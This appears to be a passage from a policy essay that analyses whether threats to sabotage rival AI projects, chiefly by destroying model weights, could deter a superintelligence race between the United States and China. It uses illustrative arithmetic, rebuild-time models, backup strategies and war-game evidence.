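Abecassis thinks delay is too weak a threat when the prize is world dominance. A government that believes a rival might get there first, or that sees superintelligence as its only route to lasting security, will accept a great deal of delay and expense. Abecassis grants that leaders are often risk-averse, and that a high chance of losing a huge investment might deter them. But fear and uncertainty could also make them take risks they would normally avoid.

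Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND made a different objection in 2025, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote. They argued that halting one's own AI programme has "essentially the same costs" as having it attacked, because the programme is lost either way. A state therefore has little reason to stop voluntarily when it could continue and hope that the attack fails or never comes.

Some simple arithmetic shows what this argument depends on. Give stopping a value of 0 and reaching superintelligence well ahead of everyone else a value of 100. Let q be the chance that attacks succeed, and X be how much worse off the state is after a successful attack than if it had stopped. The threat deters the state if

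q × X > (1 − q) × 100

Let X be how much worse off a successful attack would leave the state than stopping would, as a percentage of what the state would gain by continuing without a successful attack. If a successful attack would leave the state no worse off than stopping, X is 0 and the threat doesn't deter it. Even if the attack is certain to succeed, the state is then indifferent between continuing and stopping. For the threat to work, X has to be more than 67 if the attack has a 60 percent chance of success, and more than 11 if it has a 90 percent chance.

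A delay of a few months makes deterrence harder still, because the state might win anyway. If a developer loses three months of a six-month lead and keeps half its original chance of winning, its expected value after the attack is 50, which is better than stopping. Deterrence would then have to come from something else, such as the risk of war. A developer with only a three-month lead has more reason to fear the same attack, because it could lose its whole lead.

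Stopping may be worth more than 0, though, if the rival stops too. Hendrycks and Khoja expect states to prefer mutual visibility and leverage to an all-out race. If such an arrangement were worth 50, a state facing a 60 percent chance of losing everything would do better to accept it, because racing would be worth only 40. If a successful attack only halved its chance of winning, racing would be worth 70 and the state would refuse. As these invented values illustrate, an offer of mutual restraint can do more to change the decision than a modest increase in the chance of sabotage.

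An attacker that could reach every copy of the weights might steal them instead of destroying them. Wildeford and Delaney write in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that China very likely could steal an American model if it wanted to. Theft would close the gap between the two countries' models immediately, whereas destruction would narrow it by a few months. An attacker could also do both. Destruction is more useful to a state that lacks the chips to make good use of a stolen model, or one that fears nobody could control the model.

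### The chance that the whole chain holds

Wildeford and Delaney doubt that sabotage could be as reliable as nuclear retaliation. A nuclear attack is almost certain to bring a devastating response, but sabotage may not stop a country from building advanced AI, because developers can rebuild data centres and move training elsewhere. Fear of retaliation may also deter a state from carrying out sabotage. They note that the 2018 US nuclear posture review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, so China might prefer to risk American dominance rather than provoke such a response.

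Hendrycks and Khoja object to the nuclear comparison because MAIM means disabling a project before it becomes dangerous rather than retaliating afterwards. This answers some of the criticism, such as doubts about whether a state could still strike back after a first attack. It doesn't resolve the doubt about whether sabotage works, which matters because stopping a project in advance depends on it.

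Delaney later put numbers on the argument. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, takes the United States as the leader and China as the possible attacker, and estimates three probabilities:

| Step | Delaney's estimate |
|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence | 70 percent |
| If so, China takes action that delays American AI development by at least six months | 60 percent |
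| If both hold, the United States backs down instead of risking a world war | 60 percent |

Multiplying them gives about 25 percent. The result is sensitive to small changes, rising to 39 percent if each estimate is ten points higher and falling to 15 percent if each is ten points lower. The first two steps alone give 42 percent, so Delaney's figures imply that attacks causing a long delay are considerably more likely than attacks that also make the United States give way.

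The six-month threshold is hard to reach by destroying weights once. By the earlier estimates, a three-month rebuild sets the developer's research back only 1.3 to 2.4 months, so a six-month delay would take three to five such attacks. Delaney's 60 percent estimate for the second step also covers much more violent actions, such as missile strikes on data centres and nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere to destroy electronics, so the chance that China would cause a six-month delay by destroying weights alone must be lower.

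### When repeated attacks amount to denial

An attacker could try to turn a temporary loss into a permanent one by striking again. To keep the project without a working model, successful attacks have to come faster than the developer can rebuild. If they come at regular intervals longer than the rebuild,

share of time with a working model = 1 − rebuild time / interval between successful attacks

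If a rebuild takes four months and an attack succeeds every six months, the developer has a working model for two months out of every six, or a third of the time. If the rebuild takes three months, the developer has a working model half the time. If it takes nine months because the data and code are gone too, the developer never has one.

Real attackers can't choose exactly when they will succeed. If successes come at random times, the share is e^(−rebuild time / average interval), and the developer sometimes gets a long enough gap between them to finish rebuilding.

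| Average interval between successful attacks | Working model, regular attacks | Working model, random attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Never | 26 percent of the time |
| 4 months | Never | 37 percent |
| 6 months | 33 percent | 51 percent |
| 12 months | 67 percent | 72 percent |
| 24 months | 83 percent | 85 percent |

*(The rebuild takes four months in every row.)*

Even frequent attacks may therefore fail to stop the project completely, but they could still slow it a great deal. If research continues at 21 to 55 percent of its usual speed during a four-month rebuild, as estimated earlier, each rebuild sets the project back by 1.8 to 3.2 months. Four attacks in two years would delay it by 7 to 13 months, which is longer than Delaney's threshold and longer than most of the leads measured in the previous section.

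Abecassis has seen something similar in tabletop exercises, in which people play the parts of governments and companies. The players representing the United States and China often covertly sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed both. Abecassis had not yet seen a game in which espionage, cyberattacks or even missile strikes halted AI development, but acknowledged that the sample was small.

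The calculation also assumes that the fourth attack is as likely to succeed as the first, but a developer that has lost all its weights once will presumably change how it stores them.

### How a defender would adapt

The obvious change is to keep a copy offline, where an attacker can't reach it over the network. Suppose an attacker tries every two months and has a 90 percent chance of destroying any networked copy. A project with only one networked copy would lose it about every 2.2 months on average. With ten networked copies, each with an independent chance of surviving, the project would lose all of them about every 5.7 months. With one networked copy and one offline copy that the attacker has only a 10 percent chance of destroying, it would lose both about every 22 months.

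In practice, the networked copies aren't independent, since one stolen password might open all ten stores. That makes the offline copy even more valuable by comparison. One or two well-guarded offline copies would be enough, which limits the added risk of theft.

A threat to destroy only a developer's weights would impose hardly any burden on a developer that took it seriously, because backing up a few terabytes costs very little. This weakens Hendrycks and Khoja's argument that the threat of sabotage would drain a rival's research budget by forcing it to harden its project. Their argument is plausible for data centres, which are expensive to bury or duplicate.

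Protection doesn't necessarily stop attackers from trying. In a chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Karl Mueller notes that deterrence by denial works only if the attacker has something to lose by trying. If an attempt takes almost nothing, an attacker may as well make it even if it will probably fail. Some ways of attacking AI projects need very few resources. Mueller also warns that an adversary can attack whatever a partial defence leaves exposed. A developer that has secured its weights still has chips and power lines that it can't lock away.

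The leader also would not deter such an attack simply by threatening to destroy the follower's weights in return. Mueller compares the follower to a chess player who is happy to give up a rook for the opponent's queen. A state that is losing the race has a less valuable model, so it might welcome an exchange in which both sides lose their weights. The leader would have to threaten something else, and might hesitate to do so over a few months of lost work.

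A developer can also spread its work over several sites or hide it. Copies of weights are easy to disperse, but training is harder to split between sites. Wildeford and Delaney think advances in distributed training or underground data centres could eventually make projects hard to see and strike. The rival would then know less about how close the project was to superintelligence, and might assume the worst.

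Researchers disagree about how much protection is desirable. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda from MIRI, lists as an open question whether security for AI projects could do harm by making them less visible to other countries. Delaney suggests that people who favour MAIM should oppose the strictest level of security, so that rivals can monitor projects and interfere by hacking instead of bombing. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) similarly argues that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, MAIM would depend entirely on the threat of missile attacks, which would be dangerously unstable.

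Offline copies of weights raise this problem in a mild form, because a developer could keep them and still be open about its work and let inspectors visit its data centres. But the copies remove one of the less violent ways to slow the developer down. A rival that wanted to cause a long delay would have to attack the chips and the factories that make them, which caused delays of one to five years in the simulation described earlier. If a threat against weights deters anyone, it may be because they fear that such attacks could follow.

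### Making attacks less worthwhile

Frelinger and Mueller (2026), researchers at RAND, would give up on MAIM and make AI projects harder to stop. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* recommends that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter the military uses of rivals' AI. It draws on the developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. The strategy aims to avoid disaster however the AI race goes, so it doesn't involve winning the race or slowing it down.

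Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* describes a related plan called "Resilient Equilibrium". The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Each would gather intelligence on the other's progress and invest enough to avoid falling far behind. They would also disperse, conceal and duplicate important parts of their AI systems, and prepare the rest of society for accidents and misuse. Mazarr argues that MAIM reverses the lesson of the Cold War, because peace then depended on each side's ability to survive a first strike and retaliate, whereas MAIM depends on both sides being ready to strike first.

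For weights, resilience mostly means having a copy that survives. A backup costs little and threatens nobody directly, which fits Mueller's observation that many protective measures add little offensive power. A rival that knows the backup exists also has less to gain from an attack, and the developer can disclose that it has backups without saying where they are.

The plan is less reassuring if one country is about to pull far ahead. A country that is behind might then think the leader's resilience takes away its last chance to intervene. Mazarr thinks this is unlikely, because superintelligence should arrive in many small steps, at different times in different fields, and some of its advantages should take years to appear. Hendrycks and Khoja think an intelligence recursion could turn a small lead into an overwhelming one, and they warn that a secretive, heavily fortified race would cause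 panic.

Much of the disagreement about deterrence comes down to how soon people expect a recursion, in which AI systems develop better AI systems. If progress is gradual, a lead of a few months isn't worth a war to either side. If a recursion is close, three months could decide who gets there first. That gives the follower more reason to attack, but also gives the leader more reason to keep going despite the threat. METR's finding that Anthropic's models have been improving about twice as fast as before makes an early recursion easier to believe, although faster progress can still be gradual.

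### What models and war games can show

No government is known to have abandoned an AI project for fear of sabotage, so researchers rely on reasoning and simulated crises. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, uses game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others do. In the simplest version, a Prisoner's Dilemma, the United States and China would both gain most economically by cooperating, but each does better by sabotaging its rival, whatever the rival does. Root finds that the possibility of decisive new weapons, repeated rounds and pre-emptive strikes all make the rivalry worse. Adding shared dangers, such as AI that escapes control, can create conditions for cooperation.

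The length of the delay can change the result of such a model, as an invented example shows. Suppose that sabotaging a rival gives the attacker a benefit of 3 points, minus 1 point for risk and effort, and that the victim loses 4. Each side gains 2 points by attacking, whatever the other does, but if both attack, each ends up 2 points worse off than if neither had. If the delay were a quarter as long, the attacker's benefit would fall to 0.75 points and the victim's loss to 1. The attacker would still lose 1 point to risk and effort, so attacking would no longer be worthwhile. A model like this can show that a conclusion follows from its payoffs, but those payoffs depend partly on the length of the delay, which has to be estimated outside the model.

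War games are better at showing which options people consider and what they argue about. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) describes a board game in which players take the roles of governments and AI companies. Players whose governments seemed to be falling behind sometimes used military force to keep the front-runner from deploying transformative AI. In RAND's *Infinite Potential*, an exercise about a race between the United States and China, participants' views on how much the country that finished first would gain influenced how seriously they considered options that could destabilise a crisis.

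These games support the claim that desperate governments might attack. They are much weaker evidence about whether the attacks would work, because the organisers' rules or judgments determine how much damage sabotage does. If an organiser assumes a developer can retrain in three months, the players will find that sabotage doesn't stop the developer. Players also risk nothing real, and they know the game will end in a few hours.

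Better estimates of the rebuild delay would improve the models and the games, but deterrence depends on what leaders believe. A government might stop racing because it wrongly expected to lose two years, or keep racing because it trusted backups that didn't work. A developer could test whether its backups work by practising a recovery from its offline copy, and it could share the results only with its own government.
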